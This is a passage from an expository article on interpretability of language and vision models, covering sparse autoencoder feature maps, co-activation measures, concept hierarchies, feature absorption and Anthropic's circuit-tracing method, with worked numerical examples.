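All these methods assume that each concept is one direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied concepts that vary continuously or in a cycle. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, sentences that differed mainly in one value, such as the day of the week, a temperature or a colour. At layer 19, the activations for the days formed a loop, with neighbouring days next to each other. The activations for colours lay on a curved surface, with hue running around it and lightness as another dimension. Bhalla and colleagues call such a shape a manifold.

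The model seems to use these shapes. When the researchers moved its activations in small steps from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of its answers changed smoothly.

If the loop is a flat circle, two directions $\mathbf{v}_1$ and $\mathbf{v}_2$ and a fixed offset $\mathbf{b}$ can describe every point on it:

$$\mathbf{x}(\theta) = \mathbf{b} + r\cos\theta\,\mathbf{v}_1 + r\sin\theta\,\mathbf{v}_2$$

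where θ is the angle around the circle and *r* is its radius. An SAE could use a small fixed group of features for this, all taking part on every day but in different proportions. No single feature in that group would mean "Tuesday". Alternatively, the SAE could cover the loop with narrow features, like tiles, and have one for each day.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE and found mostly a mixture of the two. The features were active on limited stretches of a shape, but they overlapped, and there were more of them than the shape required. In the case of calendar years, most of the SAEs had some features that tracked the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

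A map with one node per feature might therefore have a good "Tuesday" node, but only the whole group of day features would show that the days form a circle. Finding that group requires a way to measure how features are linked, and the choice of measure matters a great deal.

### Links from the directions of features

Today's feature maps grew out of plots in which Bricken and colleagues, and then Templeton and colleagues, noticed that related features sat close together. Anthropic's summary of the later study lists some neighbours of the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature: Alcatraz, Ghirardelli Square, the Golden State Warriors basketball team, California's governor Gavin Newsom, the 1906 earthquake and Alfred Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*, which is set in San Francisco. The neighbours of a feature for inner conflict included features for relationship breakups, conflicting allegiances, logical inconsistencies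 and the phrase "catch-22".

Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model organises concepts at least somewhat in line with human notions of similarity. But most of the bridge's listed neighbours, including Gavin Newsom, are associated with it rather than similar to it, much as "doctor" is associated with "hospital". A list of well-chosen examples also can't show how good the match is overall.

The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two feature directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Computing it requires only the dictionary. The cosine does not show how two features are related, but the difference between their directions might. If the difference from Austria to Vienna is parallel to the difference from Switzerland to Bern, it could represent the relation "has the capital".

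Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for such parallel steps among the SAE features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and found mostly noise. They then examined the model's own activations for pairs of words with known relations. In the earliest layer, the pairs differed mainly by word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three names. The parallels became much clearer once they removed such distractions with linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method that finds the directions that best separate relations labelled in advance. The clearer groups are therefore partly a product of the method, which is probably more useful for checking a relation than for discovering one.

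### Links from co-activation

The other common approach runs text through the model and links features that are active in the same places. Suppose that feature A is present in 40 sentences, feature B in 50, and both in 30. Their Jaccard similarity works as it did for lists of properties, with sentences in place of properties:

$$J = \frac{n_{AB}}{n_A+n_B-n_{AB}} = \frac{30}{40+50-30} = 0.5$$

The subtraction is there because the 30 shared sentences would otherwise count twice.

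Li and colleagues compared this with several alternatives. The Dice score divides twice the shared count by the sum of the two totals. The overlap coefficient divides the shared count by the smaller total. The phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, also uses the number of sentences with neither feature:

$$\phi = \frac{m_{11}m_{00}-m_{10}m_{01}}{\sqrt{n_A(N-n_A)\,n_B(N-n_B)}}$$

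Here $m_{11}$ counts sentences with both features, $m_{00}$ those with neither, $m_{10}$ and $m_{01}$ those with only one, and *N* is the total. The choice can reverse which of two links looks stronger. In the last column below, features C and D are each present in 80 of 100 sentences and have nothing to do with each other, so by chance they share 64:

| Measure | A and B, in 1,000 sentences | A and B, in 100 sentences | C and D, in 100 sentences |
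|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Dice | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Overlap | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Phi | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0 |

Jaccard makes the unrelated pair look closer than A and B because, unlike phi, it doesn't account for how often two common features coincide by chance. Jaccard is safe enough if most features are rare, which is usually true of single sentences but not of whole chapters.

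Feature splitting affects these links too. Suppose "dog" is present in 100 sentences, "wolf" in 40, and both in 20. Their Jaccard similarity is then 0.17. If a larger dictionary replaces "dog" with five features, each present in 20 sentences and sharing 4 of them with "wolf", the similarity for each new link is 4/(20 + 40 − 4), or 0.07. A cut-off of 0.1 would keep the original link on the first map but remove all five new links from the second, although both maps come from the same model.

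Li and colleagues used blocks of 256 tokens from 50,000 documents and an SAE with about 16,000 features. They grouped the features by co-activation alone. With two groups, one was active mainly on computer code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers.

They then compared these groups with groups based on the angles between the features' directions. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above what they got by shuffling the labels of one set of groups. In a separate test, a simple classifier predicted a feature's co-activation group from its direction far better than from random directions (74 standard deviations). The match is certainly not an accident, but these figures don't show how close it is, because with 16,000 features even a loose tendency lies many standard deviations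 from chance.

Agreement on broad subjects does not carry over to small families of concepts. Bhalla and colleagues took three features each for days, colours and temperatures and tried five measures for sorting them back into their families. The angle between directions failed, and so did the correlation between activation strengths. The two that worked best were conditional co-activation, which is the probability that one feature is active given that another is, and a model borrowed from the physics of magnets, the Ising model. It sets $s_i$ to 1 if feature *i* is active and −1 if not, and fits

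$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

to the combinations of active features that occur. The numbers $h_i$ absorb how often each feature is active. Each $J_{ij}$ (no relation to Jaccard's *J*) is the direct tie between two features once the model has allowed for all the others.

Links between features can be negative. A "Monday" feature and a "Tuesday" feature are rarely active on the same token, and if they occur together less often than chance would predict, that suggests they belong to the same family. In blocks of 256 tokens, the same two features may well appear together, since a text that mentions Monday often also mentions Tuesday. The size of the text unit can therefore change the sign of a link, so a map has to state which size it uses.

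The comparison covered only nine features, which the researchers had chosen using labelled examples. But when they applied the Ising model to a whole dictionary without labels, it found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for measurement error and imprecision in science. They still regard the method as a workaround, because many features are active on more than one shape. They also warn that raw co-activation doesn't distinguish features that jointly represent one concept from features for separate concepts that tend to appear in the same texts.

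### Links from similar contexts

Two features that are never active together may still appear in similar contexts. In *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026) tried to link features on that basis, using 2,048 SAE features from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. For each feature, they took the 30 tokens that appeared most often near its stronger activations and joined two of these tokens if they occurred together at least three times. This gave each feature its own small graph of tokens.

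To compare the graphs, they used what mathematicians call a graph kernel. It labels each token by how often it occurs with the others, repeatedly averages the labels of neighbouring tokens, and compares how many tokens end up with each label. Graphs of the same shape get a high score even if they contain different words. The researchers sorted the features into ten clusters and checked whether each cluster's features had the same kind of token, such as letters or punctuation. Purity is the share of features that match the majority in their cluster:

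| Method | Overall purity | Purity of clusters dominated by letters |
|---|---|---|
| Graph kernel | 0.760 | 0.516 |
| Angle between directions | 0.754 | 0 (no such cluster) |
| Counts of nearby tokens | 0.854 | 0.749 |

Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues emphasise that the graph kernel found a cluster of mainly alphabetic features, while clustering by angle did not. This result is weak. Without such a cluster, the angle method's score of 0.754 appears to be the share of features with mostly punctuation and other symbols. Putting all the features into one cluster would have scored the same. The graph kernel scores barely higher, and simple counts of nearby tokens do better on both measures.

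The kernel also ignores which words a graph contains, so a legal feature and a medical one can look alike if their surroundings have the same structure. That may help to separate program code from prose, but it is not much use for linking concepts, so token counts are the better starting point for a concept map. The researchers tested the method on short artificial templates and present it as a complement to token counts.

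### A map of a biology textbook

Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) combined most of these steps in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*. They took features for layers 20 and 21 from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, with dictionaries of about 65,000 features each. Their text was *Concepts of Biology*, a textbook.

Many features that are active on a biology textbook respond to punctuation, formatting or the general style of textbooks rather than to biology. To remove them, Winnicki and colleagues also ran the model on a world history textbook and a geology textbook. A feature for commas will be active on all three books, while a feature for cell division will be active mostly on the biology book.

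They discarded features that were rarely active in the biology book, and ranked the rest mainly by how much more active they were in that book than in the others, and by how concentrated their activity was in particular parts of it. They shortlisted the top 30,000.

An automated reviewer then examined each shortlisted feature's description, sentences on which the feature was active, sentences from the other books for comparison, and the chapters and subchapters where the feature appeared. It judged whether the concept was visible in the sentences, whether it belonged to that part of biology, and whether it fitted there better than in the comparison material. The features that passed became the nodes, so every later graph depends on these decisions.

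The researchers counted a feature as present in a sentence if its highest activation on any token exceeded a threshold based on that feature's usual range. A paragraph, subchapter or chapter contained the feature if at least one of its sentences did. They computed the Jaccard similarity for each pair and kept only the strongest links of each node.

To name each link, the program collected sentences where both linked features were present and others with only one of them. It first checked that the sentences with both features supported both concepts, then proposed a short phrase for the relation. It rejected phrases that were too general or only repeated the names of the nodes.

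One link joined a feature named "yellow" to one named "national parks". The sentences with both features were mostly about Yellowstone, and comparing them with sentences that had only one of the features showed that the link concerned a place name, not a colour. This is a good reason to label links from evidence. Links can also come from spelling, as here, where "yellow" is part of the park's name.

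Winnicki and colleagues drew another graph, with directed links from features in layer 20 to features in layer 21. It uses a transcoder, a sparse network that imitates the model's computation between the two layers. A link is strong if both features are active on the same token, along with a transcoder unit that reads from the earlier feature's direction and writes towards the later feature. They consider this stronger evidence than correlation, but not "a literal claim of unique causal structure" in the model.

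### Does the map show the model or the book?

On the finished map, chapters such as those on inheritance and the respiratory system occupied separate regions. The four parts of the respiratory chapter overlapped but had different centres. Winnicki and colleagues also measured how much of the total link weight joined features from the same chapter, and how far apart such features were compared with features from different chapters:

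| Unit used to count co-activation | Link weight within chapters | Distance within chapters ÷ distance between chapters |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.870 | 0.828 |
| Paragraph | 0.811 | 0.781 |
| Subchapter | 0.575 | 0.849 |
| Chapter | 0.230 | 0.983 |

The fall from 0.870 to 0.230 is probably due more to how features are counted than to biology. A feature counts as present in a whole chapter if it appears in a single sentence, so many features will be present in many of the same chapters, and Jaccard similarity can no longer distinguish them. Sentences or paragraphs are clearly better units, but even with these, features from the same chapter are only 17% to 22% closer together than others.

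Winnicki and colleagues conclude that their method isolates "a usable map of the model's internal organization of the domain". They point out that they did not design the graph's layout or grouping to reproduce the chapters, but acknowledge that they used the chapters in selecting nodes. Their ranking favoured features concentrated in particular parts of the book, and the reviewer saw chapter titles. Two features active mainly in the same chapter can share far more sentences than two from different chapters. Selecting for such features will therefore raise the share of link weight within chapters, whatever the model has learned.

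The book's organisation could also produce the pattern, because sentences about alleles are in one chapter and sentences about lungs are in another. A program that only linked words from the same sentences, with no other information about biology, would find much of that organisation too. Winnicki and colleagues report no comparison with such a program.

The most useful control would be a map of the book's words, built with the same sentences, two comparison books, filter, and number of nodes and links as the feature map. If the word map also had about 87% of its link weight within chapters, the result in the table would reflect the textbook rather than the model. If it had much less, the difference would be a first estimate of what the model adds. The filter should also be tested separately, either by removing the chapter information from it or by selecting the features with one biology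 book and scoring their links on another.

Another control would run the same sentences from the book through a copy of the network with random weights, and train an SAE on that copy's activations. The copy would have learned no biology, but its features can still respond to particular words. Its map would therefore show how much structure comes from the text and the method alone.

To find individual links that come from the model, researchers can look for pairs of features that are active together more often than the words that usually activate them would predict. Suppose a feature for osmosis and one for differences in concentration are both active on a sentence about a raisin swelling in water, which uses neither term. Counting terms in the book would not produce that link. The two features should also be active together in other texts, such as recipes or news reports, which don't follow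 the order of a biology course.

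## Finding which concepts are broader and which narrower

To find which of two concepts is broader, researchers need a measure that depends on the order in which the two features are compared. Jaccard similarity and the angle between the features' directions are the same in either order. A map built from such measures can show that "dog" and "animal" are related, but not that a dog is a kind of animal.

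In *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Massidda and Bacciu call one concept narrower than another if everything that falls under the first also falls under the second. They took their hierarchy from WordNet, a large database of English words and the relations between their meanings. This let them combine image regions labelled "cat" and "dog" into examples of "animal", which had no labels of its own, and raised the number of concepts they could look for in image classifiers from 672 to 1,177. But a network may organize concepts differently from WordNet. To find the network's own hierarchy, researchers apply the same idea of inclusion to its activations.

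### Testing a pair of features

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "dog" feature is active on 100 images and an "animal" feature on 400, including 95 of the 100 with "dog". Then

$$P(\text{animal}\mid\text{dog})=\frac{95}{100}=0.95 \qquad P(\text{dog}\mid\text{animal})=\frac{95}{400}\approx 0.24$$

"Animal" is present in 95% of the dog cases, but "dog" is present in only 24% of the animal cases. "Animal" is therefore the broader concept, and the link runs from "animal" (the parent) to "dog" (the child). The pair's Jaccard similarity is only 0.23, so a map of undirected links could easily miss the relation.

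The mapmaker sets a threshold, such as 0.9, and draws a link wherever the probability of the parent given the child reaches it. If the probability of the child given the parent reaches it too, the two features are probably near-duplicates, and drawing both links would create a loop, which a hierarchy can't contain. The test is also unreliable for very common and very rare features. A feature active on 92% of all images will meet the threshold as a parent of almost any other feature, and for a child active on only ten images, a single image changes the probability by 0.1.

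Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, applied a version of this test to CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. They divided each image into 196 patches and trained an SAE with 8,192 features on them. Cows often stand in fields, so a test on whole images might wrongly identify "field" as the parent of "cow". On a patch that shows only part of the cow, "field" is less likely to be active.

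Their measure gives more weight to cases in which the child is strongly active:

$$C_{ij}=\frac{\sum_{p:\ i\text{ and }j\text{ active}}A_{jp}}{\sum_{p:\ j\text{ active}}A_{jp}}$$

Here *i* is the possible parent, *j* is the possible child, and $A_{jp}$ is the child's activation on patch *p*. Suppose "dog" is active on 100 patches, and "animal" is also active on 95 of them. If the activation of "dog" is 1 on those 95 patches and 0.2 on the other five, the score is 95/96, or 0.99. If it is 4 on the other five, the score falls to 95/115, or 0.83.

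Wittenmayer and colleagues drew a link if it scored 0.75 or above. They inspected the resulting hierarchies and chose the lowest threshold that kept out spurious children. A threshold of 0.9 would remove the link that scored 0.83.

The test doesn't distinguish kinds from parts. "Leatherback turtle" and "turtle shell" can both be children of "turtle", because "turtle" is active on patches that show either. Anyone who wants to pass properties down the links, as in a semantic network, has to label the two types of link separately, because leatherbacks breathe like other turtles but shells don't.

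### What the user study measured

To check the links in their map, Wittenmayer and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They assigned five people to each of 990 pairs of features from the map and 110 random pairs. For each pair, people saw the three images that most strongly activated each feature, with the active regions marked, and rated how related the two features were from 1 ("not at all related") to 5 ("fully related"). The raters considered most of the map's pairs mostly or fully related.

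This is good evidence that the links are not arbitrary, but the scale measured how related two concepts were, not which was broader, so a pair like "cow" and "field" could have scored well. The comparison with random pairs is also less useful than it looks, because the researchers excluded anyone who rated a random pair above 3.

Wittenmayer and colleagues tested direction separately, using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the judge. They gave it five images for each feature in 1,000 linked pairs. It identified a coherent concept in both sets of images for 727 pairs, and a clear parent and child in 376 of those. The direction matched the map in 300 of the 376, which they report as 79.79% accuracy. Those 300 pairs are only 30% of all the links tested. Five images may be too few to recognise a broad concept, so the true share of links running from broader to narrower could be higher, but many of the links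 may be mere associations.

### From pairs to a hierarchy

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, used the same measure with a threshold of 0.9. They had already excluded features active on fewer than 20 of 500,000 images. They then removed from the graph any feature whose children made up at least 5% of the dictionary, since such features are often active on nearly everything. They also removed groups with fewer than five features below the top one, because these were mostly noise.

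The last step is transitive reduction, which removes links that the reader can work out from others. If the graph links "animal" to "dog" and "dog" to "terrier", a direct link from "animal" to "terrier" only clutters the drawing.

A path of links does not guarantee that the features at its top and bottom are active together. Suppose "dog" is active on 100 images, "animal" on 90 of them, and "terrier" only on the other 10. The links from "animal" to "dog" and from "dog" to "terrier" both pass at a threshold of 0.9, yet "animal" is never active with "terrier". It is therefore worth testing the two ends of a path directly before relying on it.

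### Absorption

Training an SAE can produce this sort of gap. Suppose the model represents a wolf as the sum of an "animal" direction and a "wolf" direction, which are perpendicular and each have length 1. An SAE with a feature for each direction activates both at strength 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2λ. It could instead learn a single "wolf" feature whose direction includes the "animal" part. The sum of the two directions has length √2, so this feature reconstructs the wolf equally well at a strength of about 1.41, and the penalty falls to 1.41λ. A TopK SAE allows only a fixed number of active features, so merging the two leaves room for another.

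The SAE can therefore use fewer active features by keeping "animal" inactive on wolves. This produces absorption, which Grandien and colleagues call hard absorption if the parent is completely inactive. If "animal" is active on only 10 of 100 wolf images, the conditional test gives 0.10 and the map has no link, even though the model represents wolves as animals. In this example, the merged "wolf" direction has a cosine of 0.71 with "animal". A high cosine combined with a low conditional probability is a reason to suspect absorption.

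Grandien and colleagues also describe a soft form, in which both features are active but the parent gets weaker as the child gets stronger. These invented activations for four images of tennis rackets show the difference:

| Image | "Tennis racket" | "Tennis", no absorption | "Tennis", soft absorption | "Tennis", hard absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
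| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The conditional test gives 1 both without absorption and with soft absorption, because "tennis" is active on all four images in both cases. But with soft absorption, the clearest picture of a racket has the weakest "tennis" activation. Someone who monitors the model for strong "tennis" activations would miss that picture.

### Requirements for a good hierarchy

Grandien and colleagues drew up seven requirements for a concept hierarchy, four of which concern activations. In the formulas, $a_p$ and $a_c$ are how strongly the parent and child features activate, and $A_p$ and $A_c$ are 1 if that feature is active and 0 if not.

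- The parent should be active whenever the child is. The score is $P(A_p=1\mid A_c=1)$, which is the conditional test without weights.
- When both are active, the parent should usually be at least as strong as the child. The score is $P(a_p\ge a_c\mid A_p=1,\ A_c=1)$. In the table, it is 1 without absorption and 0.5 with soft absorption.
- An active parent should often have at least one active child: $P(\text{some child active}\mid A_p=1)$. If the children of "animal" are between them active on 240 of its 400 images, the score is 0.6. It need not reach 1, since some animals will have no feature of their own.
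- The parent's strength should rise and fall with that of its strongest active child. The score is a rank correlation, which would be 1 without absorption in the table and −1 with soft absorption.

They intend these to hold on average, not for every image. Given an image of an egg, a model can reasonably assign a higher probability to it being an egg than to it having come from a chicken.

The other three requirements concern meaning. Each feature should represent a concept people can understand, the children of one parent should resemble one another, and a child should be more specific than its parent. Grandien and colleagues measure a feature's specificity by the similarity of the images that activate it. Pictures of dogs are less varied than pictures of animals, so "dog" should score higher than "animal". They checked this on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with a hierarchy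 of classes, and the child scored higher than its parent in 94% of the links.

### What six kinds of SAE produced

Grandien and colleagues compared a standard TopK SAE with five designs that might encourage a hierarchy. Two are Matryoshka SAEs. One has nested dictionaries. Its first 96 features must reconstruct the activations on their own, then its first 288, and so on up to all 6,144, which pushes the early features to be broad. The other has nested sparsity and must reconstruct the activations from the 64 strongest features, then from the 128 strongest, and so on.

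EWG-SAE divides the dictionary into groups with different sparsity penalties. A matching-pursuit SAE picks features one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next. H-SAE has a built-in hierarchy of 361 upper features, each with 16 lower features under it.

The main tests used CLIP's activations for whole images, with 500,000 images for building the graphs and another 500,000 for scoring them. H-SAE came with its own graph. Depth in this table is the average over three training runs:

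| SAE | Features in the graph | Links | Greatest depth | Features at level 3 or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 2,120 | 3,011 | 3.7 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 2,641 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 1,683 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Nested sparsity | 3,341 | 6,170 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 5,776 | 2.0 | 0 |

Even the standard SAE had a usable hierarchy for about a third of its features. Child features were mostly more specific than their parents and similar to their siblings. But the parents' activation strengths did not follow their children's well, and parents were often active when none of their children were.

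Almost all the hierarchies stopped at two levels. Only the SAE with nested sparsity went much deeper, and it also had more consistent activations. However, many of its deeper nodes could be near-duplicates instead of finer distinctions. Specificity differed clearly between the first and second levels but not further down, and around 1,700 of the features had a Jaccard similarity above 0.5 with their closest sibling.

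Good reconstruction did not predict a good hierarchy. The matching-pursuit SAE left only 6% of the variation in the activations unexplained, compared with 11% to 14% for the others, but it produced no graph. This is probably because picking a similar feature adds little once the SAE has subtracted the first one's contribution.

H-SAE's built-in hierarchy had consistent activations, as its design intended, but its children were almost never more specific in meaning than their parents. In one example, the parent was active on kitchens and living rooms, while its children had no clear connection to either. Grandien and colleagues attribute this to the lower features, many of which did not represent any recognisable concept.

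The differences between designs were similar for two other models: DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model that takes text and images. This suggests that how researchers train the SAE matters more than which model they study. Soft absorption, in which a parent weakens as its children strengthen, appeared in every design and affected many groups even where the average correlation was positive. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse SAE with a consistent hierarchy might be more useful than a sparser one without it.

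### Birds, angels and billiards

Individual examples show details that the scores don't measure. In the SAE with nested sparsity, a "birds" feature had various birds as its children, and "chicken" was further divided into roosters, hens and eggs. The children of "birds" also included angels, probably because they have wings and feathers. The label is probably the error, since a name such as "winged creatures" would cover all the children and make the link sensible.

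A "pool" feature had children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. These look different, but CLIP learned from captions, and people use the word "pool" for all of them. WordNet would list swimming pools and billiards as separate meanings. This part of the map is wrong about the world but may describe CLIP accurately. Anyone who uses the "pool" feature to find swimming pools could also get images of billiards.

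Other groups made less sense. An automatic method gave the name "asheville" to a feature for birds flying against an open sky. The narrower features under it included ones for the moon and plants, which may have only the sky in common. Grandien and colleagues recommend that people inspect a hierarchy as well as score it, because the scores rely on similarities between image embeddings, not on human judgement.

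### Hierarchy as geometry

Hierarchies may also be visible in the directions of features. If a model represents a baked potato as "potato" plus something specific to baked ones, the parent's direction is part of the child's. Wittenmayer and colleagues found an example when they named each feature after the word whose CLIP embedding was closest to its direction. Their SAE had nested dictionaries, so its narrow features only added what the broad ones left out. The nearest word to one narrow feature was "Inspiron", a brand of laptop. When they added the direction of its parent, "Potatoes", the nearest phrase became "Baked Potato".

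Kiho Park and colleagues give an exact account of this idea for language models in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024). They represent each concept as a vector with a length as well as a direction, in a rescaled version of the model's space. Their account predicts that the step from a broad concept to a narrower one is at right angles to the broad concept:

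$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{animal}}\cdot(\mathbf{v}_{\text{dog}}-\mathbf{v}_{\text{animal}})=0$$

In an invented four-dimensional example, "animal" is at (1, 0, 0, 0), "dog" at (1, 1, 0, 0), "wolf" at (1, 0, 1, 0) and "cat" at (1, 0, 0, 1). The three kinds of animal are the corners of a triangle, and the "animal" vector is perpendicular to it. Moving from "dog" to "wolf" changes only the second and third numbers. If a model works this way, changing its activations from "dog" to "wolf" should not change the probability it assigns to "animal".

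In this example, the child's vector is also longer than the parent's (1.41 against 1), so length shows which concept is broader. Many SAEs lose this information because they set all directions to the same length. Grandien and colleagues build on this work but leave out the geometry, so their results neither support nor contradict it.

### Concepts with several parents

Some SAE designs, including H-SAE, allow each feature only one parent, so they produce a tree. Many concepts need more than one parent. A guide dog, for example, is both a dog and an aid for blind people, and a tree has to leave out one of these. The conditional test allows several parents, but it checks them one at a time, so it can attach a child to two copies of the same parent.

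Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, test whole sets of parents instead. Their Adaptive Graph SAE considers possible sets for each child, including the empty set, and accepts one only if it passes four checks:

1. All the parents are active together in a large enough share of the child's cases.
2. The parents' contributions add up to something close to the child's contribution.
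3. The child still improves the reconstruction when all its parents are already included.
4. The set matches the child better, by a fixed margin, than any smaller set drawn from it and any competing set of the same size.

A feature's contribution is its direction multiplied by its strength. For a child *c* with contribution **c** and a set *P* of parents with contributions **p**, the score for the second check is

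$$S(c,P)=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\mathbf{c}-\sum_{p\in P}\mathbf{p}\rVert^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\mathbf{c}\rVert^2\big]}$$

where the averages cover all inputs on which the child is active.

Suppose "guide dog" contributes (2, 2, 1), "dog" contributes (2, 0, 0) and "aid" contributes (0, 2, 0). The squared length of the child's contribution is 9. Subtracting both parents leaves (0, 0, 1), so the score is 1 − 1/9, or 0.89. Subtracting only one parent gives a score of 1 − 5/9, or 0.44, so both are needed. If the set instead contains "dog" and an exact copy of "dog", the parents add up to (4, 0, 0) and the score is 0. The 1 left over after subtracting the right parents is what the child adds, and without it the third check would fail.

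The method accepts the best-scoring sets first, skipping any that would create a loop in the graph. It then uses the graph to retrain the SAE. To counter absorption, part of this retraining splits each child's direction into components along its parents and a remainder, much as in the geometric account. It then returns the components along the parents to those parents. After retraining, the method retests all the parent sets from scratch and repeats the cycle until the features and the graph stop changing much.

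### Results for the Adaptive Graph SAE

Shen and colleagues first tested their method on artificial data made from 24 known features. Eight features had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. A child could be active only if all its parents were. The method found the correct parents for all 24 features. It also rejected all 32 decoys, such as features that were merely correlated or sets with one parent missing.

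An ordinary SAE found all 24 features and reconstructed the data perfectly, but it cannot choose parents. The better of two tree-building methods found 23 features, but identified the correct parent for only two of the eight features that had one. The artificial data followed the same rule that the method looks for, so a perfect score shows only that the method works if concepts are organised this way. It does not show that concepts in a real model are organised this way.

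They then trained the SAE on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. Of the roughly 30,700 active features, 65% had no links, 12% had children but no parents, 18% had one parent, and 5% had several. A tree allows only one parent per feature, so it would leave out links for nearly a quarter of the features that have parents. Most features, however, would have no place in either a tree or a hierarchy that allows several parents.

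For a sample of relations, Shen and colleagues checked whether the parents still predicted the child on new text, whether the child added something of its own, and whether the relation made sense to a language model that read descriptions of the features. The table gives the share that passed the last check and the share that passed all three:

| Method | Made sense, one parent | Made sense, several parents | Passed all three checks |
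|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Graph SAE | 76.9% | 75.0% | 69.6% |
| Ordinary SAE, graph added afterwards | 69.1% | 58.3% | 40.6% |
| Best method limited to one parent | 56.9% | – | 51.1% |

The first two checks closely resemble the criteria that the Adaptive Graph SAE uses to choose parents, so it has an advantage on them. The check on meaning is fairer, and its lead over an ordinary SAE there is smaller for single parents (8 points) but still substantial for several parents (17 points). A language model judged the meaning, and it is unknown whether people would agree with it. It also rejected a quarter of the relations with several parents, which is too many for anyone to use the graph without reading the examples.

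Testing sets of parents as a whole seems to help in itself. With the same SAE and the same possible parents, 35% of multi-parent relations held up on new text when the parents were chosen one by one, and 66% did when they were chosen together. Absorption on a standard benchmark was also lower, at 9% for the Adaptive Graph SAE compared with 51% for an ordinary SAE with about the same number of active features.

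One feature in the finished graph was active on references to the appellant in a lawsuit, the person who appeals. Its three parents covered phrases about appeals courts, forms of the words "appeal" and "appellant", and the parties to a lawsuit. All three parents were active in 442 of the 484 cases where the child was active, or 91%. The child was active in 442 of the 448 cases where all three parents were, but in no more than 38% of any one parent's cases. On the second check, the three parents together scored 0.55, the best pair 0.45 and the best single parent 0.25. Shen and colleagues chose this example because its vocabulary is easy to read, so it is probably clearer than most.

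## Tracing which concepts act on which

A "dog" feature and an "animal" feature can be active on the same inputs without either affecting the other, so researchers have to intervene on one to show that it influences the other. They have to run the model again for every feature they test, and even a short prompt can activate thousands of features. Calculating all the links first and then testing the ones that seem to matter takes less compute.

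Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed circuit tracing at Anthropic, mainly on a small research model with 18 layers, and described it in *Circuit Tracing*. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. The method produces an attribution graph, which covers a single prompt and the model's next word.

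### How circuit tracing works

Language models of this type have two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one word's position to another's. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which contain the neurons, process the information at each position. Both take their input from a running total of activations, called the residual stream, and add their output to it.

The first step is to replace the MLPs with a transcoder, the kind of sparse network that Winnicki and colleagues used between two layers for their biology map. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts the output of every MLP in the model. Its features each read from one layer and can write to that layer and every later one:

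$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$, $\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$ holds the strengths of the features that read from layer $\ell'$, and each $W$ is a table of learned weights. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of about 235 active per token.

With its MLPs replaced, the 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because the researchers left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence. But a replacement that gives a different token half the time can't explain a particular answer, so the researchers add back the transcoder's error at each layer and position for the prompt under study. These corrections appear in the graph as error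 nodes, which have outgoing links but no incoming ones.

They also hold attention fixed, so that each position draws on the others exactly as it did when the original model ran. The output now matches the original's, and everything between one feature and the next consists of adding and of multiplying by fixed numbers. The link from a source *s* to a target *t* is then

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

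where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight of the path to the target, added up over all direct routes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a path weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature. The link is 2.0. If "state" contributes another 0.6 and an error node 0.4, "Texas" receives 3.0 in total, and it is active if this exceeds its threshold.

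The full graph can have millions of links, so the next step is pruning. The program ignores the signs of the links and scales those coming into each node so that they add up to 1. "Dallas" then accounts for 0.67 of the input to "Texas". If "Texas" accounts for 0.6 of the input to the answer "Austin", and "Dallas" directly for 0.1, the total influence of "Dallas" on the answer is 0.1 + 0.67 × 0.6, or 0.5. For a whole graph, with the scaled links in a table *M*, the calculation is

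$$B=M+M^2+M^3+\cdots=(I-M)^{-1}-I$$

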